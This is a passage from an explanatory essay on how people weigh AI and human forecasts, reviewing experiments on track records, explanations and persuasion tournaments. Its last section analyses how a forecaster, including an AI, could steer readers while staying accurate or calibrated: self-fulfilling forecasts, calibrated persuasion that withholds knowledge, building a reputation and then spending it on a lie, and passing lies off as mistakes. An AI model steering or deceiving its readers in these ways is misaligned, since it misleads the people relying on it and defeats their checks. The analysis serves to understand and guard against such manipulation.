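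A forecaster can therefore gain influence by sounding sure, as long as readers don't see the results. Someone who reads a forecast in the news is usually in the position of the third group. The forecaster's record may be on a website, but finding it takes time, and readers are less likely to look for it when the forecaster says 98% than when the forecaster says 60%.

### Algorithm aversion and its reversal

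These advisers were all presented as people. Early research suggested that readers would judge a machine more harshly. In 2009 Önkal and others gave people identical forecasts and found that they preferred those labeled as an expert's to those labeled as a computer's. In 2015 Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people who saw an algorithm make errors avoided it afterward, even when it was more accurate than a human forecaster. They named this more specific pattern "algorithm aversion." If people generally reacted this way, a public track record could hurt an AI forecaster, because any honest record includes misses.

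Logg, Minson and Moore found the opposite effect in 2019, algorithm appreciation, in which people sometimes rely more on an algorithm than on a person. The literature review in *Hot Hands or Cold Bots?* (Herold, Lambrecht and Wengström, 2025) reports that people tend to prefer the algorithm when its competence is obvious or the task seems objective. These experiments predate chatbots, so hardly any participants could have had years of everyday experience with AI.

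Herold and colleagues tested whether people draw the same conclusions from an AI's record as from a person's. They recruited 900 people online and analyzed the answers of 810, leaving out the fastest and slowest participants. Each participant saw 24 records, each showing the successes and failures in eight attempts, and decided for each record whether to count on the ninth attempt succeeding. Everyone saw the same records, but some participants learned that they came from AI models predicting share prices, others from people doing the same, and others from rolls of dice.

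To measure how much the record mattered, the researchers compared each mostly successful record with its mirror image, in which every success became a failure. When the source was a person, participants counted on the next success 61 percentage points more often after the good record than after the bad one. The difference was 56 points for AI and 30 for dice. The gap between people and AI is small. It could be due to chance in a simple comparison, but it was statistically clear in a regression that used every individual decision. Participants gave an AI with a good record most of the confidence they gave a person with the same record.

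Participants then learned how many of their own bets had been right and chose an AI or a human source for one last round. Some had been randomly assigned good results and others bad ones. Of those who had been judging AI records, 65% chose AI again after good results and 47% after bad ones. Of those who had been judging human records, 25% stayed with a human after good results and 12% after bad ones. Bad results made people less likely to stay with either source, and the two drops did not differ significantly.

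That is some evidence against the 2015 pattern, though the feedback was about the participants' own bets and only indirectly about the forecaster. The overall preference for the AI is clearer, since between 75% and 88% of people who had so far seen only human records or dice chose it. Some of them may have been curious.

### AI forecasts without a record

Investors were less welcoming in the experiments in *Man vs. Machine* (Stradi and Verdickt, 2024), which had 3,600 American participants in total. In the main experiment, 1,800 people with investing experience estimated the return of the S&P 500 share index over the next 12 months, read a forecast of 5% with a one-sentence explanation, and then estimated again. Everyone read the same text, but it was attributed to analysts at the bank Goldman Sachs, Goldman Sachs analysts using AI tools, or an AI model alone.

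On average, investors moved about halfway toward the forecast, so someone who had expected 8.3% would come down to about 6.6%. They moved significantly less when the analysts had used AI. They also rated the AI model as the least credible source and the unaided analysts as the most credible. The AI model's low rating could be due to its not having a famous bank behind it, but the bank's name can't explain why its analysts had less influence when they used AI.

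The investors in these experiments did not see how accurate any of the sources had been, so they relied on assumptions, some of them poor. In another experiment, with 600 people, Stradi and Verdickt told some participants what method the AI used. Investors moved further toward the forecast when they read that the AI used ordinary least squares, a standard way of fitting a straight line to data, than when they read nothing about the method. Describing the method as a deep neural network had no such effect. Yet according to research that Stradi and Verdickt cite, simple regressions are the least accurate of the usual machine-learning methods for forecasting returns, and deep learning is considerably better. Stradi and Verdickt suspect that the simpler method was more familiar or that complicated methods put investors off.

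The experiments date from August and September 2024, and attitudes to AI may have changed a good deal since then. The penalty also varied between groups, with women, Democrats and people who knew more about AI responding more to forecasts that involved it.

If the problem is that investors don't know how good the AI is, publishing its accuracy should help. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026) tested this on a different task. Each of 377 Americans saw 160 photographs of faces. For each one, they estimated the probability that the person was over 21, then saw an AI assistant's prediction of whether the person was over or under 21 and could revise their estimate. Half the participants knew nothing about the AI. The other half read that it was right about 76% of the time, better than most humans, and saw its success rates for each age group again in every round.

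The information made almost no difference to how the two groups revised their answers or how accurate they ended up. Across both groups, participants were right 61.8% of the time before the advice and 66.2% afterward, while the AI was right 76.3% of the time. Anyone who had copied all of the AI's answers would have been more accurate than 91% of the participants.

Participants were especially reluctant to follow the AI when they were unsure themselves. Those who gave a 45% chance that the person was over 21, and then saw that the AI's answer was "over", typically raised their estimate by about 8 percentage points. By Bayes' rule, the published success rates would justify a rise of about 24 points if the AI's mistakes were unrelated to the participant's own. The mistakes probably were related, since both judged the same photograph, but that is unlikely to explain the whole shortfall. Participants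 changed their estimates much more when the AI contradicted a firm opinion. Those who were nearly certain that someone was under 21 raised the chance of "over" from 2.5% to 32% on average. This was reasonable, because their firm opinions were often wrong.

These results don't establish that readers ignore an AI's track record. At the end, participants who had never seen the accuracy figure guessed that the AI was right 67% of the time, and those who had seen it said 68%. The true figure was not far above what people already assumed, so it gave them little reason to change their behavior, and those who saw it didn't fully take it in. Kovach and colleagues didn't test an AI with a success rate of 55% or 95%, which might have had a larger effect.

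The form of the record may matter too. Önkal's students saw on one chart after another how close the forecast came to the actual price, and the participants who guessed weights saw their adviser succeed or fail five times. Kovach's participants read a percentage, and a published Brier score is more like that than like watching individual forecasts succeed or fail.

### Small differences and lucky records

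In the experiments where a record did govern influence, the good and bad advisers were very far apart. The poor stock adviser's errors were five times as large as the good one's, and the advisers in the weight-guessing experiment were either always right or always wrong. Real forecasters seldom differ so much, and the leading AI systems differ by only a few places in a tournament. None of these experiments shows that readers would respond to such a small gap. Readers are more likely to notice whether a forecaster has a visible record at all. When Bright Line Watch prints an AI system's tournament results next to its forecasts, it puts readers in something like the free-feedback condition, at least for the system's general reputation.

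Readers probably don't allow for luck either. In the first stock experiment, everyone received advice on the 12 new stocks that was off by 9.1%. Students who had seen the accurate record relied on this advice most, though its error was about three times what they had reason to expect. They couldn't have known this, because the researchers had set it up, but anyone who picks the adviser with the best recent results runs the same risk. All 12 prices also came from the same period, so a real adviser could have earned such a record with one correct guess about the whole market. Önkal and colleagues recommend withholding track records from people who weigh experts' forecasts unless the records reliably predict future accuracy.

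A track record may sway even readers who don't believe that skill is possible. Herold and colleagues cite a 2015 experiment by Powdthavee and Riyanto in which people paid for predictions of plainly random outcomes after seeing a short streak of correct predictions. On average, one guesser in 16 will call four coin tosses in a row correctly, so anyone who starts with enough guessers can find one with a perfect record.

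Participants in Herold's own dice experiment made the opposite mistake. They knew that a roll succeeded if it beat a hidden threshold, which stayed the same throughout a record. A record with six successes in eight rolls therefore suggested that the threshold was low. If every threshold from one to six was equally likely, the chance that the next roll would succeed was about 70% after six successes and 30% after two. Participants should always have bet on whichever outcome was more common in the record.

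Participants did this far less consistently for dice than for share-price predictions. Short-term price movements are so hard to predict that six correct predictions out of eight are weak evidence. When the dice successes came late in the record, participants became less willing to bet on another, as if the luck were due to run out. They seem to have judged by the type of source, expecting a person's or an AI's success to continue and a die's to even out, although the dice records were probably the better guide to what would happen next.

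## What an explanation adds to a forecast

To measure what an explanation adds to a prediction, researchers have to give everyone the prediction and show only some of them the explanation. Önkal's students saw an adviser's record but no reasons, and the people who argued with chatbots heard reasons from a system with no record, so neither kind of experiment can measure this.

An explanation could increase a forecaster's influence in several ways. It could give readers evidence about the event, as when a depositor learns from it that regulators have refused a bank a loan. It could make the forecaster seem competent, so that readers who can't judge the reasons still assume that someone who writes fluently about banks understands them. Or it could substitute for a track record and stop mattering once readers know how accurate the forecaster is. Evidence should help readers tell good predictions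 from bad ones, whereas an impression of competence should make them more likely to follow either.

### Predictions with and without reasons

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment of this kind with 320 people recruited online. Half judged whether people in an American census earned more than a certain amount, and the rest judged whether secondary-school students had passed a course. For each case, participants saw a table of facts, such as a student's absences and weekly study time, and a prediction that GPT-4o had made from the same facts. GPT-4o's predictions were correct about three-quarters of the time for incomes and two-thirds for students.

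A quarter of the participants saw only the prediction. The rest also saw an explanation that was neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive, depending on their group. The three kinds were similar in length and appeared word by word, as a chatbot's answers do. After some practice, each participant judged 20 cases and learned after each one whether their answer was right.

The researchers expected more persuasive explanations to reduce accuracy and increase reliance, the share of cases in which a participant's answer matched the AI's. Neutral explanations increased reliance compared with the prediction alone (p = 0.03). Somewhat persuasive ones seemed to do the same, though that result could be due to chance. Extreme persuasion did not increase reliance further, and its effect was, if anything, smaller. Participants may have found the extreme explanations unconvincing because of their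 exaggerated and manipulative language. They also took much longer to answer after reading them.

None of the explanations had a detectable effect on accuracy. In an exploratory analysis, Marusich and colleagues found that people who saw only the AI's prediction had some ability to spot its mistakes, and followed it more often when it was right. When people also saw an explanation, their reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as their reliance on right ones.

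When there are only two possible answers and the AI is right with probability p,

change in accuracy = p × (rise in reliance when the AI is right) − (1 − p) × (rise in reliance when it is wrong).

Suppose p is 0.7 and an explanation raises reliance by 5 points on both right and wrong predictions. Accuracy then rises by 3.5 − 1.5 = 2 points, which an experiment of this size could easily miss. If the explanation instead raised reliance by 5 points on right predictions and lowered it by 5 on wrong ones, accuracy would rise by 5 points, which would be much harder to miss. The results are therefore more consistent with an explanation that makes people a little more deferential in general than with one that helps them judge each case.

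Reliance differs from weight of advice because participants gave no answer before seeing the prediction, and some would have agreed with it anyway. But the feedback let everyone see when the AI was right or wrong, and explanations still increased reliance, so a visible record did not make reasons irrelevant. The record was short, though, and an AI that is wrong about 30% of the time may not have reassured anybody.

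### Longer explanations and more confidence

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked 301 Americans to estimate how likely a language model's answers were to be correct, judging only by what it wrote. Most of the questions were too hard for participants to answer themselves. When participants read the models' ordinary explanations, they gave a randomly chosen correct answer a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When answers were ranked by the probabilities the models assigned to them internally, the figure was 75% to 78%. The explanations therefore conveyed little of the useful information the models had about their own reliability.

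In a second experiment, answers came with a long explanation, a short explanation, or only a statement of the model's confidence, about nine words long. Participants were more confident in answers with short explanations than in answers with none, and long explanations increased their confidence further. They became no better at telling right answers from wrong ones, scoring 54% with long explanations and 57% with none, a difference that could be chance. Similarly, in the political persuasion trials, chatbots that made more claims were more persuasive whether or not the claims were true.

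Participants paid attention to how much confidence the model's wording expressed. When Steyvers and colleagues kept only the responses whose wording matched the model's internal confidence, participants' estimates tracked the truth more closely. A forecaster who publishes a probability already supplies this kind of information. A layperson may learn more about how far to trust a forecast from a well-calibrated probability than from several paragraphs of reasons.

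### Adding the reasons afterward

In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) separated the AI's prediction from the explanation by showing them to the same person in turn. The 27 participants, all master's students, solved visual puzzles by picking the shape that completed a pattern. They read that the AI had been right about 76% of the time, and they earned money for each correct answer.

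Participants got 37.0% of the puzzles right by themselves, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8% after seeing its explanation, which was either a written argument or a heatmap of the image. Their confidence on a five-point scale was 3.66 at the start, 3.61 after the AI's answer and 3.81 after the explanation. Seeing the AI's answer led people to change their own, and the explanation mainly made them more confident in the answers they had. With so few participants, though, the study could have missed a small effect on accuracy.

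A track record can also mislead because it averages over all questions, including easy ones on which the reader would have agreed anyway, but readers need it most when they disagree. The published percentages imply that the AI was right in 108 (52%) of the 206 cases the researchers analyzed where a participant's first answer differed from the AI's. The 76% also combined results from two systems. One had scored 88% on a standard set of these puzzles, and the other, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had solved ten of 16.

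Explanations were far more useful in another experiment by Cohen and colleagues, in which 80 students answered logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The researchers chose questions so that the AI was right on 60% of them. Students who saw only its answers got 48.5% right. Those who also saw explanations by ChatGPT-5 got 72.5% right, better than the AI itself. They followed its correct answers 89% of the time, compared with 63% for those who saw only the answers. When it was wrong, they found the right answer 48% of the time, compared with 28%.

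Reasons should have this effect if they work as evidence. An LSAT question contains everything needed to solve it, so a student can check each step of an argument against the text. Written arguments about shapes are harder to check. In a similar experiment with 100 students and visual puzzles, when the AI was wrong, those who read explanations found the right answer only 16% of the time. This was the lowest rate of any group, although the differences between groups could be due to chance. The experiments also used different models, so the researchers can't tell how much of the contrast comes from the type of question.

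The reasons for a forecast are usually harder to check than an LSAT argument, because readers have to take most of the facts on trust. An AI system's explanation also may not describe how the system reached its forecast. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, warns that an explanation can be readable and persuasive without reflecting the model's decision process. Finding a mistake in such an explanation doesn't necessarily reveal one in the forecast.

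### A deliberately flawed forecasting assistant

An early experiment on AI advice about real forecasts had a puzzling result. In November 2023, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024, *AI-Augmented Predictions*) asked 991 people to forecast six numbers for the end of that year, including the dollar's value in rubles and the number of commercial flights operating worldwide. Some could consult a version of GPT-4 Turbo instructed to reason like a superforecaster. Others could consult the same model instructed to be overconfident and ignore base rates (how often similar things have happened before). A control group had an older, weaker model instructed not to forecast.

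Users of the good assistant made errors 24% smaller than the control group's, and users of the flawed assistant made errors 28% smaller, a difference within the margin of error. When the researchers asked each assistant for its own forecasts, the flawed one was further from the truth on all six questions. It overestimated the number of refugees and migrants who would reach Europe across the Mediterranean almost sixfold.

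One question, about the computing power of the Bitcoin network, explains much of this. Many people seem to have misunderstood it, some perhaps confusing computing power with Bitcoin's price, and the flawed assistant's users did better largely because they gave much higher numbers. Without that question, the good assistant reduced errors by 41% and the flawed one by 29%. The researchers decided to exclude the question only after seeing the data, so the ranking is tentative, but the flawed assistant helped whether or not the question is included.

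Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that discussing numbers with a capable model made people think harder. A simpler possibility is that most people have no idea how many flights there are in a day, and even a biased model can give them the right order of magnitude. Users did not simply adopt the assistant's errors. On the flights question, the group with the biased assistant was the most accurate of the three, even though that assistant's forecast was 46% too high and the good assistant's was only 4% too low. The assistant may also have given different answers in different conversations.

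The experiment doesn't show what the reasons contributed, because both forecasting assistants gave numbers as well as reasons and the control model was not supposed to give forecasts. No group worked without AI. The models are also long out of date. By 2026 the best AI systems were probably as accurate as superforecasters on one prominent benchmark, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

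### Four months of argument

The participants in these experiments were mostly laypeople and had little time. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, by contrast, 169 experts and superforecasters spent four months in 2022 forecasting threats to humanity and explaining their forecasts to one another. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the organizers offered incentives for accurate forecasts and for rationales that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

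Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither the experts nor the superforecasters changed the other group's views much. The experts put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, compared with the superforecasters' 0.4%.

This is awkward for both the argument view and the track-record view. The experts had specialist knowledge and months to explain it, but they did not win over the superforecasters, nor did they defer to the superforecasters' proven records. The experts could reply that a record on short-range questions may be weak evidence of skill at forecasting the year 2100, and the superforecasters that an expert on a danger may overestimate it.

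Karger and colleagues think that participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed, because the outcomes were too distant for a wrong forecast to embarrass them. The people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, which fits this explanation. They also overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of AI risk.

But the tournament's format may have limited how much argument could persuade. In an account quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, Peter McCluskey, one of the superforecasters, complained that participants had to spread their efforts over 59 questions instead of concentrating on the main points of disagreement. He did report a modest success with another participant, who thought it a mystery how an AI could understand causality. McCluskey pointed him to Judea Pearl's work, which led him to think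 that the problem might be solvable. This addressed one specific doubt, and the participant probably had others.

In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with 22 people and a single topic, the risk that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Half were worried and half skeptical, and most of the skeptics were superforecasters. Over eight weeks the typical skeptic spent 80 hours and the typical worried participant spent 31. By the end both groups could summarize each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain the outcome well.

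The worried group's median forecast fell from 25% to 20%, and the skeptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. In percentage points, the worried group moved about a fifth of the way toward the skeptics, who barely moved. Odds give a fairer comparison for probabilities this small. The worried group's odds of catastrophe were about 330 times the skeptics' at the start and about 210 times at the end, so the two groups still disagreed enormously.

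Even this movement was only partly due to argument. Six worried participants lowered their forecasts, and three said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4. The skeptics generally distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps, but said they would change their forecasts if researchers showed that AI systems had dangerous capabilities. Both groups also expected to learn a lot from whether their peers changed their minds.

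Familiarity with the arguments may explain why 80 hours of discussion did not do more, when chatbots moved strangers' political opinions by about a fifth of the distance in a few minutes. Many of those strangers probably had weakly held opinions and were hearing the arguments for the first time. People who have studied a question for years already know most of the arguments, so hearing them again gives them no new evidence. If so, argument influences the public much more than it influences specialists.

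Reasons can even reduce the influence of a forecaster with a good record. Alexander, who later rejected the treaty forecasts, had put the risk of extinction from AI at 33% before he read the tournament's results. He writes in Astral Codex Ten that he lowered his estimate to between 20% and 25%, roughly a third of the way toward the participants' figures, because so many experts and accurate forecasters disagreed with him. He stopped there because he thought the superforecasters' arguments, as McCluskey described them, were bad. He might have lowered his estimate further if he had seen only their forecasts and records.

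### Varying the record and the reasons together

Readers who can't check an explanation seem to treat it mainly as a sign of competence. That is the best interpretation of people's greater confidence in longer explanations, whether the answers were right or wrong. The LSAT results show that readers can also use reasons as evidence, but only when they are able to test them, and few readers can do that for a forecast about inflation or a treaty.

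It is less clear whether reasons can substitute for a track record. Marusich's participants all received feedback and Cohen's puzzle solvers all read the same 76% figure, so neither experiment shows whether reasons matter less when the record is better. Önkal's experiments varied the record but included no reasons. In a direct test, all readers would see forecasts from the same AI forecaster, some with its record, some with its reasons, some with both and some with neither.

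Suppose readers give a forecast a weight of 0.2 when they see it alone, and adding either the forecaster's record or the reasons for the forecast raises this to 0.4. If the record and the reasons contribute separately, readers who see both should give the forecast a weight of about 0.6. If readers use the reasons only as a substitute for a record, the weight should stay at 0.4, because the reasons tell readers who know the record nothing more about the forecaster. The weight could also exceed 0.6, since a good record might make readers more willing to believe the facts in the argument.

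The questions would need to have known answers or resolve soon, so that researchers could see whether reasons increased the weight readers gave to good forecasts more than to bad ones. Another group should read equally long explanations with weak reasoning, to separate the effect of an argument's quality from that of its length. The experiment would also have to be large, because finding out whether one factor changes the effect of another takes about four times as many participants as detecting an effect of the same size from either factor alone.

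Marusich's data allow a weak version of this test. Each participant saw 20 cases drawn at random from a pool of 46, so the AI was more accurate for some participants than for others. By a rough calculation, its accuracy for a participant would typically have differed from the average by about eight percentage points. Researchers could check whether explanations had less effect on people who had already seen the AI do well, but these differences in accuracy are small and each group had only 40 people.

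## How an accurate forecaster can still steer its readers

If readers follow forecasters with good track records, a forecaster has to stay accurate to keep its readers. This seems to protect them, because a forecaster that misled them would be wrong more often, its record would get worse, and they would go elsewhere.

Clumsy lies can hurt a forecaster's record, but a forecaster can sometimes improve its score by influencing the event it forecasts. It can also stay perfectly calibrated while withholding much of what it knows. A good record can help it gain more from a later lie.

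### The forecast with the best expected score

Suppose a bank has a 30% chance of failing, and a forecaster knows this and cares only about its Brier score. In the drift model, publishing a forecast q changes the probability of failure from p to φ = αq + (1 − α)p, where α is the forecaster's influence. The expected Brier score then has two parts:

expected score = (q − φ)² + φ(1 − φ).

The first part comes from the forecaster's error, and the second from the unpredictability of the event, which is greatest when φ is 50% and is zero when φ is 0 or 100%. A forecaster without influence can reduce only the first part, so it does best by reporting the truth. One with influence can also reduce the second by making the event more predictable.

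If α is 0.1 and the forecaster says 29% instead of 30%, the probability of failure drops to 29.9%. The error adds about 0.00008 to the expected score, but the event also becomes more predictable, which subtracts 0.0004, so the small lie improves the forecaster's expected score.

Bigger lies eventually stop paying, because the error is squared. Chan works out the best report, which for α below one half is

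q = [2(1 − α)p − α] / [2(1 − 2α)],

or the nearer end of the scale if the formula gives a number below 0 or above 1. For the bank with a 30% base probability, it gives these results:

| Influence (α) | Best report | Probability of failure afterward | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% | 0.2100 |
| 0.1 | 27.5% | 29.8% | 0.2095 |
| 0.3 | 15% | 25.5% | 0.2010 |
| 0.4 | 0% | 18% | 0.1800 |

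A forecaster who always said 30% would have an expected score of 0.21 in every row. The gain from steering is almost zero at α = 0.1, but it is 18 times as large at α = 0.3 and 60 times as large at α = 0.4. A good track record raises α, so the steering forecaster gains more by misleading readers when they trust it more.

Once α is above one half, the best report on this bank is 0%. At α = 0.9, the forecaster says the bank is certain to survive, the probability of failure falls to 3%, and the expected score is an excellent 0.03. That outcome is good for depositors, but the forecaster pushes toward whichever certainty is closer, 0% or 100%. If the base probability were 70% and α were 0.4, its best report would be 100%, which would raise the probability of failure to 82%.

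Readers could catch some of this by checking calibration. At α = 0.4, 18% of the banks that the forecaster calls perfectly safe would fail. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, for the Brier score, the gap between the forecast and the actual failure rate cannot exceed α/2, which is 20 points at α = 0.4. (They write the limit as α/√2 because they count the error on both outcomes, failure and survival.) In their simulations, the worst cases reach the limit for every α up to 0.5. Above that, the gap shrinks because the event increasingly follows the forecast. At α = 0.9 it is 3 points for this bank, so a calibration check is least effective on the most influential forecasters.

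A different scoring rule can help. For events with two outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues show how to design a rule that makes the forecaster's best report as close to the truth as one likes, provided there is a known limit on how sharply the event's probability changes with the forecast. But such a rule rewards precision very unevenly. A human forecaster might gain millions of dollars from being precise about an event with a two-in-three chance, and a few cents from being equally precise about a coin toss.

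Even then, when several forecasts would each come true, the forecaster would prefer some to others. In the newspaper example, such a rule would reward either 10% or 90% the most among the three accurate forecasts. With three possible outcomes, as in a three-way election, no scoring rule can bring the error arbitrarily close to zero. For forecasters with little influence, the unavoidable error grows at least in proportion to their influence.

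Developers rarely train a forecasting system on the consequences of its own forecasts, but *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) lists several ways one could still come to steer its readers. A system might search through possible forecasts for the one with the best expected score. It might learn from historical data to pursue accuracy and keep doing so once its forecasts have influence. Or companies might keep whichever systems score best in use. This last route requires no planning by the system, but at α = 0.1 the advantage from steering is so small that luck would usually outweigh it.

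### Calibrated forecasts that persuade

A forecaster that cares about something other than its score has more room to steer its readers. Suppose storms hit a coastal town on 30% of days, and the town evacuates whenever the forecast chance of a storm is at least 50%. The forecaster knows every morning whether a storm is coming. Inland hotels pay the forecaster, so it wants as many evacuations as possible.

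An honest forecaster would say 100% on stormy days and 0% on calm ones, and the town would evacuate on 30% of days. The hotels' forecaster says 50% on every stormy day and on an equal number of calm days, and 0% on the rest. Its forecasts are perfectly calibrated, because storms come on exactly half of the days when it says 50% and on none of the days when it says 0%. Yet the town evacuates on 60% of days, twice as often as it would with honest forecasts. No calibrated forecaster could cause more evacuations, because at least half of the days with a forecast of 50% or more must be stormy, and only 30% of all days are.

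The town gains nothing from these forecasts. A 50% threshold makes sense if the town loses 1 when it evacuates and 2 when a storm catches people at home. With no forecasts, it would never evacuate and would lose an average of 0.6 a day (30% of 2). With honest forecasts, it would lose 0.3. With the hotels' forecaster, it evacuates on 60% of days and loses 0.6, the same as with no forecasts.

The missing information does worsen the Brier score. The hotels' forecaster scores 0.15, compared with 0 for complete honesty and 0.21 for someone who says 30% every day. But residents can't know that 0 was possible unless somebody achieves it. If the next-best forecaster scores 0.16, the hotels' forecaster ranks first. The more skilled it is than its rivals, the more accuracy it can give up and still rank first.

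Economists call this kind of strategy Bayesian persuasion, from a 2011 paper by Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow. In their model, a sender commits in advance to a rule for what to say in each situation. The sender can benefit even though the receiver knows the rule and reasons perfectly. The commitment is the hard part to explain, since a sender who sees that no storm is coming might prefer to break the rule and call for an evacuation anyway.

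*Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (Jain and Perchet, 2026) shows that a calibration test, which is meant to keep a forecaster honest, can replace the sender's commitment in Bayesian persuasion. In the paper's game, a forecaster makes a long series of forecasts about events whose statistical pattern is stable over time. The reader knows nothing about the events in advance and acts on the forecasts as long as they match the observed frequencies. If they don't match, the forecaster faces a heavy penalty. A forecaster who knows the true probabilities can earn exactly as much in the long run as the sender in Bayesian persuasion, because passing the test makes its misleading forecasts believable.

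Jain and Perchet also show that a calibrated forecaster's predictions can be less precise than its knowledge, but not more precise. In one of their examples, the true chance of rain is 80% on some days and 20% on others. A forecaster that mixes the two kinds of day in the right proportions can say 60% and 40% and pass the calibration test, but one that says 100% and 0% will fail.

A forecaster can profit from being vague. Jain and Perchet describe a financial website that knows each day whether the chance of a good market is 5% or 95%. Users spend longer on the site when its forecast leaves them unsure, but precise forecasts help its reputation. Depending on how much each benefit is worth, the site's best calibrated policy can be to say 15% or 85%. To stay calibrated, it has to say 85% on one in nine of the days when it knows the chance is 5%.

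Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved in 1998 that someone with no knowledge of how the events arise can produce calibrated forecasts, so calibration doesn't show that a forecaster knows anything. But Jain and Perchet find that knowledge increases what a forecaster can gain from persuasion. The hotels' forecaster could not have doubled the evacuations without knowing which days were stormy.

These proofs show what is possible, and they assume that readers accept a calibrated forecaster's probabilities as given. A town with its own barometer would be harder to mislead, because it could notice that some days forecast at 50% looked much safer than others.

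Checking whether readers regret following the advice doesn't solve the problem either. Tang, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Persuasive Prediction via Decision Calibration*, study forecasts that are right on average across all the cases in which a reader takes a given action. Readers who follow such forecasts could not have done better by consistently replacing one action with another. The coastal town is in this position, since its losses would have been the same if it had stayed at home on all the 50% days. But this standard only compares responses to the same forecasts, so it doesn't measure how much better the town would have done with honest ones.

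Tang and colleagues also give an algorithm that learns from past data which forecasts best serve the forecaster's goal within these limits. With a single reader, it does nearly as well as a forecaster who knew all the underlying probabilities and chose from the same set of forecasting rules. Their example goals are benign: a government agency might want its climate forecasts to lead farmers to plant a wider variety of crops, and an electricity company might want its forecasts to encourage people to save power. The same mathematics applies whether or not the goal is good for readers.

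Many events, unlike storms, respond to forecasts. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that forecasters can always find calibrated forecasts for such events efficiently, even when the events respond in sudden jumps, though the forecasters may have to randomize. This goes further than the fixed-point argument, which needs a smooth response and doesn't show how to find the forecast.

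Perdomo gives an example in which calibration leads to a terrible forecast. If the forecaster says 50% or less, the probability of the event turns out one point higher than the forecast. If it says more than 50%, the probability turns out one point lower, so no single forecast is exactly right. A forecaster that chooses at random between 50% and just above 50% is almost perfectly calibrated, because the errors cancel out. But its Brier score is about 0.25, the worst any forecast could get here. By saying 0%, it could have made the probability 1% and scored about 0.01.

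Perdomo concludes that a good forecaster of social events has to steer them as well as describe them. That is reasonable if accuracy is the only aim. But a forecast of 100% would have made the event almost certain instead of almost impossible, and it would also have scored about 0.01, so accuracy alone is no reason to prefer either forecast.

### Building a reputation and spending it

The forecaster could also change its policy, staying honest for years and then stopping. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) describes someone who must decide whether to trust another party whose motives are uncertain. In the theory, people become credible by consistently providing accurate and valuable information, so even someone with bad motives has a reason to be reliable for a while. The theory also describes situations in which that person benefits from exploiting the reputation.

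Suppose a forecaster's reputation will bring it $20 million in future income, and one false forecast would destroy that reputation. The forecaster may honestly answer hundreds of questions on which lying would gain it $1 million, then lie on one where the gain is $50 million. Until then, its record looks the same as an honest forecaster's, because lying would have gained it less than its reputation was worth on every question so far.

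The record also makes the lie more effective. In the earlier calculation, typical skilled results on fifty questions roughly doubled a newcomer's weight of advice, so a lie told after those questions would move readers about twice as far as one told before them.

A forecaster who is about to retire or sell the business has less reason to protect their reputation, and so may be more tempted to use it to steer readers. A company that sells AI forecasts could also build a reputation with one model and then use it to steer readers with another sold under the same brand, without either model's behavior changing.

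A forecaster can lie more than once if readers can't tell its lies from ordinary mistakes. *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets* (Benabou and Laroque, 1992) extends Sobel's model to insiders and market gurus whose private information is good but imperfect. Since even honest ones are sometimes wrong, the public can't be sure whether a false announcement was a lie. Opportunists can therefore manipulate prices repeatedly without anyone fully finding them out.

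For example, suppose an honest insider is right 80% of the time. An opportunist with the same information says the opposite of what it believes on one question in ten, so it is right 74% of the time. The opportunist would typically have to answer about 285 questions before its record favored dishonesty over honesty by 20 to one, and by then it would have lied about 28 times. If honest insiders were never wrong, the first lie would expose the opportunist.

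Benabou and Laroque conclude that regulators may need to restrict trading by insiders where it is hard to verify whether announcements are truthful. A company that published its AI's forecasts and also let the AI bet on the same events would have a similar conflict of interest. The forecasts could move prices in favor of the AI's bets, and those that proved wrong would look like a good forecaster's ordinary mistakes.

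Readers who learn only from experience are vulnerable in another way. Jain and Perchet consider a reader who ignores calibration and responds to each forecast with whichever action has worked best after that forecast so far. The event has a 20% chance on some days and an 80% chance on others, and the forecaster uses only two words, "low" and "high". It uses them truthfully for the first half of the game and then swaps them.

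The reader's tally for "low" starts the second half at 20%. It climbs toward 50% as the new cases come in, although the true chance on those days is now 80%. The reader changes its behavior, but too little, because the old honest cases still count as much as the new ones. In Jain and Perchet's example, the forecaster earns an average of about 2.55 over the whole game, but it could earn at most 2 from a reader who tested its calibration. A reader who gave more weight to recent cases would notice the change sooner but would also overreact more to bad luck.

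Real readers may also be slow to withdraw their trust, as they were from the advisers who misjudged every stranger's weight.

### Conditional forecasts, rivals and the best achievable score

If a forecast affects an event only through what its readers do about it, they can avoid being steered by asking for a separate forecast for each action they might take. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives the example of an epidemic. A forecast of many cases proves wrong if it leads the government to impose social distancing that prevents them. A forecast of few cases also proves wrong, because the government does nothing and cases rise. But a forecast of many cases without distancing and few with it can be right whatever the government decides.

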